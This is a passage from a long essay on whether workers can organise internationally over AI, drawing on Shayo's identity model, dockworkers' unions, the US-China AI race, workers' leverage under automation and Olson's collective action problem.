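This effect could be strong enough for a short threat to change a country's politics for a long time. The numbers above can illustrate this, though the example is an inference from his model and not one of his results. Suppose the country starts with class identity and a 50 per cent tax, and a foreign threat halves the attention people pay to income. The lead that a poor person requires drops from 27 to 13.5. The nation's actual lead of 20 is now enough, so the poor switch to the nation and vote the tax down to 34 per cent. If the threat then passes,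 the required lead returns to 27, but the actual lead has risen to 41.3, so nobody switches back.

National success can have the same effect as national danger. If a triumph in science or war added 10 to the nation's status, its lead at a 50 per cent tax would be 30, again enough to end class identity.

Extending the model to workers abroad is also an inference, and the result is mostly discouraging for internationalists. The world's typical worker speaks a different language from a Swedish cleaner and earns far less, so on both distance and status the cleaner has more reason to identify with Sweden than with workers worldwide. AI researchers are a more hopeful case because they mostly publish in English, attend the same conferences and belong to a prestigious profession. A researcher in London may feel closer to one in Hangzhou than to a data labeller in Nairobi. If the model is right, people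 are more likely to identify with an international profession than with an international class.

### The survey evidence

Shayo tested the model mainly on surveys from the 1990s. One of them measured national identification in 22 democracies by asking, for example, how strongly people agreed that they would rather be citizens of their own country than of any other. In all 22, people with lower incomes tended to identify more with their nation, and the relationship was statistically significant in 18. He explains this partly by status, since rich people have another prestigious group to identify with.

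Another set of surveys asked people how proud they were of their nationality and whether incomes should be more equal. In 26 of 30 surveys, people who were very proud supported redistribution less than people with similar incomes who were not proud. In most Western democracies, the difference was as large as the effect of multiplying a household's income by 1.5 to 3. Belgium, Italy and Spain did not clearly fit the pattern, and neither did most poorer countries, where region, religion or caste may matter more than class.

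He also compared countries, measuring redistribution by how much taxes and benefits raised the poorest fifth's share of income. In established democracies, national identification accounted statistically for 60 or 72 per cent of the variation in redistribution, depending on which of two measures of identification he used. West Germans had little national pride and redistributed a lot, while Americans had a lot of pride and redistributed little.

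These numbers are only correlations. The 60 per cent comes from 32 surveys of little more than a dozen countries, several of which appear three times. Germany's history could explain both its lack of pride and perhaps some of its politics. Including newer democracies lowers the figures to 25 and 49 per cent. The pattern among individuals makes pure coincidence less likely, but very proud people may also be more conservative for other reasons. Half of the model went untested because there were no comparable data on how strongly people identified with their class.

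Fouka and Serlin (2026), in *Migration and the Making of the English Middle Class*, have since tested part of that half by examining whether workers in England and Wales identified less with the working class when migration brought in culturally different workers. Nobody surveyed Victorian workers about their identity, so Fouka and Serlin inferred it from the names parents gave their children, some of which were much more common among manual workers. They compared siblings in census records from 1881 to 1911, and measured cultural distance by how often people from different places had married each other.

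Parents became less likely to give their children working-class names when the local working class became more distant from the family. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, because it compares siblings, who have the same parents and much the same background. Where this distance was greater, workers were also less likely to belong to a union, according to about two million membership records. A large increase in distance (two standard deviations) was associated with a Labour vote about three percentage points lower, when the party's average was below five percent.

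The migrants were mostly from other parts of Britain, so fairly small cultural differences were enough to weaken class identity. The effect was not permanent. By 1911 locally born workers outnumbered newcomers in the cities, the urban working class had become more alike, and Labour's support was growing there. Internationalists could take some encouragement from this, although workers in different countries do not usually come to live near one another.

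### Whether the nation helps workers

Some political philosophers think that national identity supports redistribution. David Miller argued in *On Nationality* (1995) that people will make sacrifices for strangers they regard as compatriots and trust to do the same, so a democracy that wants social justice needs a common nationality. Yael Tamir, in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), pointed out that the welfare state already assumes that citizens owe more to each other than to foreigners, so many liberals who defend it rely on nationalism without admitting it. Both describe something close to mutual solidarity, and no group larger than the nation has practised it on a scale that noticeably affects people's taxes.

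Their view is compatible with Shayo's model if it concerns the rich. A rich person who identifies with the rich wants no redistribution, but one who identifies with the nation might accept some if the nation's standing depended on how its poor lived. Shayo found little sign of this in his surveys.

Heddesheimer and Sichart, in *National Identification and Support for Redistribution*, found that stronger national identification raised support for redistribution in all income groups, most of all among people with high incomes. They used the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2023 and compared answers around the dates of international football matches, which stir up national feeling at moments that have nothing to do with tax policy. This design is much better at separating cause from coincidence. However, a football match can also put people in a generous mood, and a feeling that lasts a few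 days may not have the same effect as a lifelong attachment.

The results may conflict because they concern different things. In *Testing the national identity argument*, Miller and Ali (2013) separated attachment to a nation, pride in it, how critical people's patriotism is, and whether they define the nation by citizenship or by culture. They found that these were only weakly related and affected support for the welfare state differently. The relationship also varied between the United States, Canada and Britain. Shayo measured mostly pride, and someone can be deeply attached to a country without being especially proud of it.

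If Miller is right, internationalists who attack national loyalty could weaken workers' support for each other at home, but if he is wrong, national loyalty weakens class politics there. This disagreement has limited bearing on premise (2), because the surveys did not cover redistribution abroad and so cannot show whether Europeans who identify less with their nation would do more for workers in Kenya.

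### How nations and classes are made

Benedict Anderson called nations "imagined communities" and argued that printing did much to help people imagine them. Publishers seeking buyers printed books and newspapers in languages that many people could read, and someone reading the morning paper could picture thousands of strangers doing the same. States later used schools, censuses and maps to similar effect. Anderson did not think nations were fake, since people die for them. He was not optimistic about class as a replacement either, and began *Imagined Communities* (1983) with the wars of the late 1970s between Vietnam, Cambodia and China, all of which had revolutionary Marxist governments.

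If people made nations, they can presumably make other communities too, but Anderson's account suggests that this takes institutions and a lot of time. States have usually had more of both than unions, and a strong motive as well. *National Identity, Public Goods, and Modern Economic Development* (Skaperdas and Testa, 2024) uses a model to argue that elites gain when commoners identify with the nation, because the two groups then fight less and the state can raise more revenue. The state also provides more public goods, so the commoners are not necessarily being fooled, which fits E. H. Carr's explanation of 1914.

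Institutions can also lead people to identify beyond their nation. *European Identity and Redistributive Preferences*, a study of three decades of survey data, found that joining the euro strengthened people's European identity and weakened their national pride by a comparable amount, which suggests that national feeling is not fixed. But the euro had the backing of governments and a central bank, and people used it every day.

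A stronger class identity would not necessarily be international. *Identity Spillovers*, from the University of Vienna, describes two survey experiments in which Leonardo Carella and Francesco Raffaelli showed people the message that immigration threatened particular groups, such as the working class or Christians. People who opposed immigration then became more likely to identify with those groups. For them, identifying as working-class was partly a way of opposing foreigners, much as it was for the American unions that campaigned to keep Chinese workers out.

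Rising inequality might not help internationalists either. It lowers the status of the poor, which makes identifying with the nation more attractive to them, although one would expect it to make workers more conscious of class. Shayo's later review, *Social identity and economic policy* (2020), therefore concludes that inequality can strengthen nationalism and reduce redistribution. By the same reasoning, if AI moves income from wages to profits, many of the people who lose out could turn to nationalist politics. This is an inference, and it depends on how much workers' incomes differ from the average to begin with.

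### Dockers and their community of fate

The best evidence for premise (2) comes from dockworkers' unions. *In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi 2013) compares four transport unions over eighty years. Two of them, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the American west coast and the Waterside Workers Federation in Australia, regularly took up causes that did nothing for their members' pay. The dockers who refused to load pig iron for Japan in 1938 and to unload South African cargo in 1984 belonged to these two unions. On 1 May 2008 the ILWU stopped work at every west coast port to protest against the Iraq war. The other two unions, the Teamsters and the International Longshoremen's Association, discouraged such campaigns.

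Ahlquist and Levi argue that a union can enlarge its members' "community of fate", the people whose struggles they regard as their own. Its leaders first have to prove that they can deliver what members joined for, such as good pay. They also need rules that let members know what to expect from the leadership and from each other. Only then can they ask members to give up a day's wages for strangers. The comparison between the ILWU and the International Longshoremen's Association on the east coast is persuasive because both represent dockers, so the job itself can't explain the difference. Four unions are a small sample, though, and radicals built the ILWU in the 1930s, so it may have attracted unusual people from the start.

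*Provoking Preferences* (Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi, 2014) partly addresses that problem. It surveyed people affiliated with the ILWU, the union of American west coast dockers, and compared them with otherwise similar people outside it. The dockers probably gain more from trade than any other manual workers in the country, yet their union vocally opposes trade liberalisation. The affiliates' views on trade were hard to explain by their economic position and fitted much better with union influence. Unmeasured differences between the two groups may remain, but the result goes against the usual assumption that workers' opinions follow from their jobs.

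It is less clear that these opinions serve workers abroad. People in Chinese and Vietnamese factories make goods that pass through Los Angeles, and they might well want more trade. The ILWU shows that an organisation can change whom its members care about, and even persuade them to oppose something that benefits them, but not that its members have correctly judged what foreign workers need.

By this account, many technology workers' campaigns have started in the wrong order. The DeepMind union drive, for example, grew largely out of concern for people in Gaza, before the union had won its members anything. It could still succeed, because people who already share a moral conviction don't need a union to give them one. But its organisers may find it hard to recruit colleagues who lack that conviction until the union can also offer more ordinary benefits.

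### The AI race as a threat from abroad

American leaders of both parties have presented AI as a contest with China. Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to the technology on security grounds, and Donald Trump has said that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Technology companies have done the same. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the government to protect AI firms' ability to train on copyrighted material, and warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. OpenAI was using competition with China to argue against a specific group of workers at home, the writers and artists who wanted to be paid.

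Others have better reasons for believing what they say about China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has supported limits on chip sales because he thinks democracies should have the most powerful systems, and the limits do not obviously enrich his company as a subsidy would. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes some advocates as sincere but others as seeking government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

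Transformer also reports evidence that the story misrepresents what China is trying to do. Sceptics usually point out that Beijing's plans focus more on using AI throughout the economy than on being first to build a superhuman system. This fairly describes official policy, but executives at Alibaba and DeepSeek have talked openly about building very general AI, and a country can pursue both. The sceptics have a stronger case that talk of a race makes cooperation harder, since each side can use the other's statements to justify its own.

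In Shayo's terms, the AI race is a threat, which makes nationality more salient, and a competition for prestige, which raises the status of the winning nation. One would therefore expect it to make workers identify more with their nation and less with their class. American opinion so far only partly fits this expectation.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June. Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, another 34 per cent thought it somewhat important, and 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. Three times as many people believed that China was ahead as believed that America was. The groups that cared most about leading were not the ones that the model would suggest:

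| | Leading is extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 26% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% |

Poorer people tend to be more nationalist, but here people without degrees were less enthusiastic about the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a similar gap for people with a high school education or less, and adds that people who know AI applications better consider American leadership more important. Perhaps the case for American leadership has mostly reached people who follow the subject, or perhaps graduates expect to share in the gains. Education is not the same as income, so these results don't refute the model, but they do suggest that enthusiasm for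 the race is not simply working-class patriotism.

Support for leading in AI also looks weaker when people have to choose between that and stricter rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes another poll with a similar result. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants copyright protection, commissioned that poll and had an obvious interest in the answer. But the two polls agree, and they are consistent with Pew Research Center's figures, because people can want their country to lead and still want something else more.

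Measuring how the race message affects people who hear it takes an experiment rather than polls like these, and few such experiments have been run. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* presents an early one, which tested messages about an arms race between the two countries. It concludes that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. Otherwise people may favour both military investment and cooperation with China without noticing that one could hinder the other. No experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about the race makes workers less willing to act with workers in the rival country, which is the question that would matter most for premise (2).

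Opinions that people hold in peacetime may also not last in a crisis. In 1914, German socialists were demonstrating against war a week before they voted to fund it. A serious cyberattack or a crisis over Taiwan could make the rivalry feel like an immediate danger, and people who now prefer strict rules might quickly change their minds.

### Researchers born abroad

The message that the United States is in an AI race with China has an unusual effect on the people who build the technology in America, because so many of them come from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. When Meta announced a new superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all eleven researchers it introduced were immigrants,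 and seven were born in China.

A threat that brings most Americans closer to their nation may push these researchers away from it. They have lived among Americans and share their profession, but the message draws attention to the one attribute they do not share. This too is an inference from the model. One example is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, made up about 40 per cent of his reasons, and that he believed most of his colleagues disagreed with such statements. He moved to another American company, as someone with scarce skills easily can, instead of organising those colleagues or returning to China.

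Most others seem to have stayed as well. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Their staying is weak evidence of which nation they identify with, since good pay and interesting work would be enough to explain it.

The American state treats foreign researchers and engineers differently from their American colleagues. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's military modernisation. Under the export rules, an engineer who shows certain controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa is treated as having exported it to China, even if they work in the same office. Because green cards are capped by country of birth,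 Chinese and Indian engineers can wait many years for permanent residence, which prolongs their dependence on the employer that sponsors them.

Suspicion has effects beyond those of the rules. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics over undisclosed ties to China. The government dropped several of these cases, including one against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Respondents chose to take part, so the true figure may be lower, but even a much lower figure would be worrying.

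China now restricts foreign travel by leading specialists and some of their relatives. A Chinese researcher in California who might want to talk to former classmates at DeepSeek about a common position on dangerous research, for example, therefore has two governments to worry about. The classmates may not be able to attend a conference abroad, and he may not want American investigators to find their messages on his phone. Researchers like him are best placed to share a professional identity with colleagues across the Pacific, because they know the language and have friends on both sides, but showing that identity is also most dangerous for them.

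Foreign-born organisers have survived such pressure before. Harry Bridges, an Australian, led the ILWU for four decades. Between 1939 and 1955 the American government repeatedly tried to deport him or revoke his citizenship on the grounds that he was a Communist. Every attempt failed, and Bridges won twice in the Supreme Court. But he had a large union that could campaign for him and help pay his lawyers, and few AI researchers on visas have such support.

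## What power workers have over AI, and what automation does to it

The dockers' union could fight for Harry Bridges because its members could close every port on the American west coast. Most people who work on AI cannot stop anything so valuable by walking out, and AI may be able to do part of their work while they are gone. Premise (3), that workers have power over how firms and states build and use AI, is therefore much more plausible for some groups than for others, and automation could make it less true over time.

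### Where workers' power comes from

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) defines power as the capacity to realise class interests, so workers' power depends partly on how well they can counter their employers' power. He distinguishes structural power, which workers have simply because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties and other organisations.

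Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, further divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if an employer would struggle to replace them, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low or they could live for a while without a wage. An AI researcher whom three companies want to hire has this kind of power. Workers have workplace bargaining power if a stoppage in their part of production would halt much other work. A train driver who delivers parts to a car factory that keeps no stock has workplace power, even if thousands of people could learn to drive the train.

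Institutional power consists of rights and procedures guaranteed by laws or agreements, such as an employer's duty to bargain with a recognised union. The idea draws heavily on the work of the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi, whose power resource theory attributed the growth of welfare states to workers' strength. *Power resource theory revisited* traces that strength to workers' position in the labour market, their unions and the industrial relations institutions around them. Institutional power can outlast the conditions that produced it. A union may win a right during a boom and still use it in a slump, although a government can narrow such rights, as South Korea's labour ministry did in September 2026.

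Critics of Korpi, most prominently Peter Swenson, argue that employers took a leading part in building welfare states. Korpi (2006) defended his account against them. The disagreement may matter less for AI than it seems, because employers in both accounts need workers. They make concessions either because strikes can hurt them or because they want a secure and capable workforce for their own reasons. An employer who needed almost no workers would have little reason to make concessions under either account.

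### Strikes follow factories

Companies can escape a strong union by moving, but Silver's *Labor Movements and Capital Mobility* (2003) argues that "where capital goes, conflict goes". The book uses a database of newspaper reports of labour unrest around the world from 1870 to 1996. Its chapter on the car industry follows the centre of unrest from North America through Western Europe to newly industrialising countries, including Brazil and South Korea. Each time, car makers went looking for cheaper and more docile workers. But mass production gave the new workers the same ability to halt an assembly line, and strong labour movements emerged almost everywhere the industry expanded quickly.

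Relocation therefore weakens workers in the place that loses the factory and strengthens them in the place that gains it, though the new workers usually gain less than the earlier ones did. Companies that introduce a product make unusually high profits for some years, mostly in rich countries, and can afford generous settlements. By the time production reaches a poorer country, competition has reduced those profits, so workers there may be just as able to stop production but have less to win.

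Unrest also moves between industries, and its centre shifted from textile workers in the nineteenth century to car workers in the twentieth. Textile workers had less workplace power, because they worked for many small firms that did not depend on each other, but they were consistently more militant. They made up for their weak position with city-wide unions, political parties and alliances with nationalist movements. Silver concluded that there is no regular link between strong workplace power and militancy.

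Newspaper reports miss some strikes, so the broad trend is more certain than the details. But Silver's forecast that rapid industrialisation would bring major unrest to China has held up well. Films for Action's *Struggles at the Point of Production* describes a later wave of Chinese strikes as the newest example of this pattern. China does not allow independent unions, so the strikers could not turn their structural power into a lasting organisation.

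If labour conflict follows capital, the AI boom should bring disputes to chip plants and data centres, where much of the money is going. The Samsung dispute fits this, though one dispute is weak evidence of a pattern.

### A rough measure of leverage

A simple ratio shows how substitutes affect a strike. It is an illustration and leaves out a good deal:

leverage = (1 − s)R / C

R is the firm's daily loss if all work stopped, and s is the share of output that substitutes (managers, other plants, workers abroad or machines) can keep going. C is the strikers' combined daily loss, mostly in pay. The ratio is then the firm's loss per unit of money the workers lose.

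Suppose R is 100 and C is 10. If substitutes can maintain only a fifth of output, s is 0.2 and leverage is 8. If they can maintain nine-tenths, s is 0.9 and leverage is 1. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 would halve leverage to 0.5, so the last steps of automation reduce leverage by a larger proportion than early steps of the same size.

Automation that stops short of replacing everyone can have the opposite effect. Suppose AI takes over nine jobs in ten, but the remaining workers do something essential that it cannot do. If they strike, R is still 100 and s may still be 0.2, but C is now only 1, so their leverage is 80. Something like this happened to dockers. Containers eliminated most of their jobs, and the people who lost them lost their leverage too, but the few who remain can still close a port, and some are among the best-paid manual workers in the world.

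The ratio also leaves out how long each side can hold out. A firm with large reserves may outlast workers who have no savings, even if it loses eight times as much each day. Before a strike begins, each side's bargaining power depends on what both sides believe about s. A manager who convinces staff that AI could replace them gains an advantage whether or not it can. The American scholars Frances Piven and Richard Cloward, whom Silver cites, argued similarly that globalisation weakened labour largely by destroying workers' belief in their own power.

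### Who could stop what

AI researchers would do almost no damage on the first day of a strike. JS Tan, who spent years trying to unionise the technology industry, told Blanc (2026) in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* that many technology workers are building future products, so a company can keep selling its present ones without them. The damage could become large after a few months if a rival pulled ahead.

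Researchers have more leverage when they threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did to bring back Sam Altman. But this leverage depends on their being hard to replace, and AI already writes much of the leading labs' code and does part of their research. Drago and Laine (2025) observe in *The Intelligence Curse* that it is hard to buy the best people today, partly because talent is rare and partly because talented people often care about things other than money. AI that does research would not be rare, because it can be copied, and it would not have other priorities that money can't satisfy.

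Chip workers have more workplace power than anyone else in the industry. The government's estimate for the threatened Samsung strike works out to a loss of roughly 21 million won a day for each striker. If each striker gave up half a million won a day in pay, which is only a guess, the loss would be about 40 times that amount, assuming nothing replaced the strikers' work. Chip plants are highly automated, so machines would have replaced some of it. When a smaller Samsung union struck in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production.

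Clarissa Redwine, Tan's co-author, calls the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their data centres, a "critical chokepoint". But their technicians may not be able to halt these services by stopping work. The companies design them to survive the loss of a building, so s is high unless people stop work at many sites at once. The electricians who build data centres may have more leverage. Their skills are scarce, many in the United States already belong to a union, and every month of delay leaves expensive chips idle.

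Data workers resemble nineteenth-century textile workers. They work for contractors, who can move a project to another country, and AI can do some of the labelling. In These Times' *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI* quotes a visitor to an annotation centre in East Africa who found conditions "akin to a digital sweatshop". The ratio is misleading here because C is tiny when pay is a few dollars a day, even though that may be all a family has.

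The historical comparison suggests that data workers need associational power to compensate. Silver describes how American cleaners and other low-paid service workers organised across whole communities rather than around one employer, because their jobs with any single contractor were insecure. Large companies and universities had subcontracted the work to these small contractors and could afford to pay more. Data workers' contractors also have rich clients, but those clients are usually on another continent.

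People outside the AI industry can influence how their own employers use AI, and some have considerable power there. Teachers have power even though they are not part of a tightly connected production line, because parents have to stay at home when they strike, but a teachers' strike would hardly affect AI developers. Similarly, a nurse who walks out over a new diagnostic system hurts the hospital far more than the company that sells the system, unless other hospitals then cancel their orders. To affect how AI develops, rather than where it is used, most workers have to rely on votes, laws and their role as customers.

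### The argument that AI weakens workers everywhere

Until now, when workers lost power in one place or trade, others usually gained it later in another. Two texts from 2025 explain why AI could end this pattern.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without a sudden takeover. In its account, economies, cultures and states mostly serve human needs fairly well, in part because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. These systems also have to take account of people because they cannot function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

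If AI replaces human work, unions lose leverage because employers have an alternative. An industry that people refuse to work for on moral grounds can use capable AI instead. Workers who lose their wages also lose influence as consumers, whose spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy.

Automation also makes states less dependent on their citizens. States now need people to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that taxes AI companies, runs its offices with AI and keeps order with autonomous weapons could still hold elections. But voters would have little leverage if it ignored them, because they could not withhold anything it needed.

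Silver argued in 2003 that automating war weakens workers' political power. Governments in the early twentieth century depended on workers to staff mass armies and munitions factories, and they extended the vote and social insurance in response to the power this gave workers. Governments that automate war no longer need workers' enthusiasm for it, so one of the main pressures behind those rights disappears.

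Drago and Laine describe how the change might begin inside a company, when managers stop hiring junior staff because AI can do their tasks for perhaps $10,000 a year. As the systems improve, layoffs move up the organisation until only the top executives remain, and they might go too. States that live on profits from AI would resemble oil states, which can collect money without a productive population. Many oil states neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. By analogy, an "intelligence curse" would remove governments' and firms' incentive to invest in people. Many parents would still want a human teacher, for instance, but the government would have no economic reason to fund the school.

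Both versions depend on four assumptions:

- Firms and states look after people largely because they need their work, taxes or military service.
- AI will be able to do nearly all of this work, at lower cost.
- Competition will push firms and states to use it, including those that would prefer not to.
- Votes, laws and public opinion will not protect people once the need for them has gone.

### How strong the argument is

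Evidence from oil states is mixed on whether governments neglect people they do not need. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar oil and gas revenues per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers think they face. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, shares its oil wealth widely. A 2019 study found that countries with fairly strong democracies generally escaped the political damage that oil did elsewhere.

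These cases suggest that institutions can protect people if they exist before the money arrives. But even oil states need people to run ministries and serve in the army, so they are an imperfect guide to a state that needs almost nobody. Pensioners may be a better test. Rich democracies spend heavily on them, though most no longer work and will never fight. They do vote, which suggests that votes have force of their own. A defender of the argument can answer that the officials and police who uphold election results are still human, and that most of them expect to be pensioners one day.

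Even if AI eventually does nearly all work, the period before then could be good for workers. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first because people still do tasks that AI cannot, and collapse only as full automation approaches. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), the Portuguese economist Nuno Teles argues that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but that employers will use it to simplify work and hold down pay. Workers would then lose marketplace power even if they kept their jobs.

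People have announced the end of labour movements before. When assembly lines spread in the early twentieth century, observers were sure they would ruin the unions, because the lines made craft skills obsolete and filled factories with immigrants who had little in common. The assembly line later became one of the strongest weapons workers ever had. This is a good reason for caution about similar predictions now, but the analogy has a weakness, because assembly lines needed new workers to replace the old ones, and AI that could learn any new job as cheaply as the last would not need them.

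*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. The assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment could lead to unrest, a collapse in demand or a government ban on the technology, and any of these might halt progress while workers still had leverage. But a ban would have to survive competition from countries without one.

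Employers may sometimes benefit from organised workers. Wright proposed that employers' interests follow a reversed J curve as workers gain power. Employers do best when workers are disorganised and lose as workers gain power, but beyond a certain point stronger unions begin to help them. For example, such unions can organise training, and workers who feel secure in their jobs are more willing to accept new technology. Wright did not test the curve systematically. If it is right, a firm introducing AI could benefit from a strong union, but only as long as it needs its workers' cooperation.

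Others accept that workers are losing power but blame employers' choices more than the technology. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant sees AI as the latest tool in a centuries-old struggle, and says bosses are using it to deskill and destabilise workers. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) argues that the industry's plans depend on weakening workers. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British centre-left think tank IPPR, concludes that political choices will decide the outcome and that progressives should rebuild workers' power now.

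Kulveit and colleagues warn that a political solution, such as taxing AI and supporting people with the money, would solve the economic problem but make people depend on the government just as it came to depend less on them. People would have to trust the government more while having less power over it. This warning applies to almost any scheme for redistributing AI's profits, national or global.

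The argument that automation weakens workers' power is strongest for strikes, because withholding labour would achieve very little if AI could do nearly all work. It is weaker for votes, because pensioners and the citizens of oil-rich Norway show that people can keep their rights without being economically necessary, at least while other people run the state.

### What has happened to technology workers

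Programmers are an early test of how automation affects workers' power, because AI is good at their work and they used to have a strong bargaining position. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan and Redwine describe how that position changed. Until about 2022, engineers who disliked a job could quickly find another, so companies offered them perks and often lived up to the progressive values that staff expected. Then interest rates rose, and companies became less willing to spend on staff. Tan adds that many executives cut jobs in diversity programmes, AI ethics and content moderation partly because they wanted to regain control over their employees.

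Organising declined and perhaps reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025. Redwine sees new efforts since then, mostly about AI. For example, a photograph in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) shows members of the New York Times Guild rallying in May 2026 for stronger protection against AI and for better pay and health care.

Tan and Redwine are organisers arguing for a cause, but they are frank about their own side's failures. Their best example is the strike by the newspaper's technology staff on election day in 2024. The union was well organised, many people took part, and it chose the busiest day of the year, but nothing major broke. Working software will usually still work the next day without the people who wrote it, so s was already close to 1 before AI played any part.

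The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline, since employers gained the upper hand in 2022, when AI could do much less programming than it can now. But AI may be making the decline worse, especially for people early in their careers. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford economists in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent in just over a year. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment in this group 19 per cent below that of its peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. This roughly fits the first stage that Drago and Laine describe, in which companies hire fewer juniors and keep the rest of their staff. Cautious hiring after the boom could also explain part of it.

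The same change may have made premise (2) more plausible. Redwine says that in the late 2010s organisers had to persuade technology employees that they were workers at all. Organisers no longer have to do this, but employees are now afraid to act. Top researchers, who still have many job offers, are an exception.

### Whether a common loss would unite workers

E. H. Carr described how workers became loyal to states that gave them something, and Silver asked whether this could be reversed. If workers lose their bargaining power over governments, they may once again have no country in Marx and Engels's sense and turn to each other.

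AI would give workers in different countries at least one common interest. Workers in Sweden, Kenya and China would all lose if firms and governments no longer needed them, and each country would find it hard to prevent this alone. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Governments therefore face much the same assurance problem as the unions of 1914, since each could restrain automation more safely if it knew that the others would too.

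After the loss, however, workers' interests would probably diverge. People without wages would depend on what their own government gave them, and few governments would pay foreigners. Governments would also have less reason to admit immigrants, who could no longer contribute by working. Drago and Laine foresee something like "a global caste system based on country of birth". The citizenship premium could then matter more than it does now. Silver adds that insecure workers have often used race, nationality or gender to claim protection that others do not get. Workers therefore have the clearest common interest in preventing the loss, while most still have jobs and many do not yet believe they are in danger.

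Automation would also weaken one of the main ways in which workers abroad can help a strike, which is to refuse work that the employer diverts to them. Take the earlier figures again, with R at 100 and C at 10, and suppose that AI and workers abroad together can keep nine-tenths of output going. Leverage is 1 in every case below if the workers abroad accept the diverted work, but what their refusal adds depends on how much AI can do:

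| Output AI keeps going | Output workers abroad could keep going | Leverage if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 9 |
| 50% | 40% | 5 |
| 85% | 5% | 1.5 |

Solidarity abroad multiplies the strikers' leverage by nine in the first case, but in the last case workers abroad could make the same sacrifice and achieve very little.

Workers could still help by cutting off the supply of something AI needs. Advanced chips come from a few plants, mostly in East Asia, and a strike there would affect AI companies everywhere. But the workers with this power, such as Samsung's chip staff, are often the ones who gain most from the boom. Data workers and junior programmers have more to complain about but much less ability to disrupt the industry. An alliance would therefore need the workers with more power to use it on behalf of the others, probably at some loss to themselves.

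Laws and collective agreements partly address this difficulty, because a data worker can rely on a legal right without being able to halt production. Workers would have to win such rights before automation removes most of their structural power, and courts and governments would have to keep enforcing them afterwards.

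## How workers organise across borders

Workers who want such rights have to organise first, and a shared interest is often not enough to make people organise. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose 10,000 data workers in several countries want higher pay, and every $50 a worker gives to a campaign raises the group's total pay by $500. If they all give, each pays $50 and gains $500. But all 10,000 share the gain from each contribution, so a worker who gives $50 gets back only five cents of it. Whatever the others do, each worker is better off keeping the $50, so the campaign never starts.

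Olson thought that small groups could often avoid free-riding, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and the others notice who is missing. Large groups have to compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders can't get. In his view, unions had grown mostly through compulsory membership, picket lines and services such as insurance. These methods work badly over long distances. No law makes a data labeller in Manila pay dues to a federation in Switzerland, and an online platform is hard to picket.

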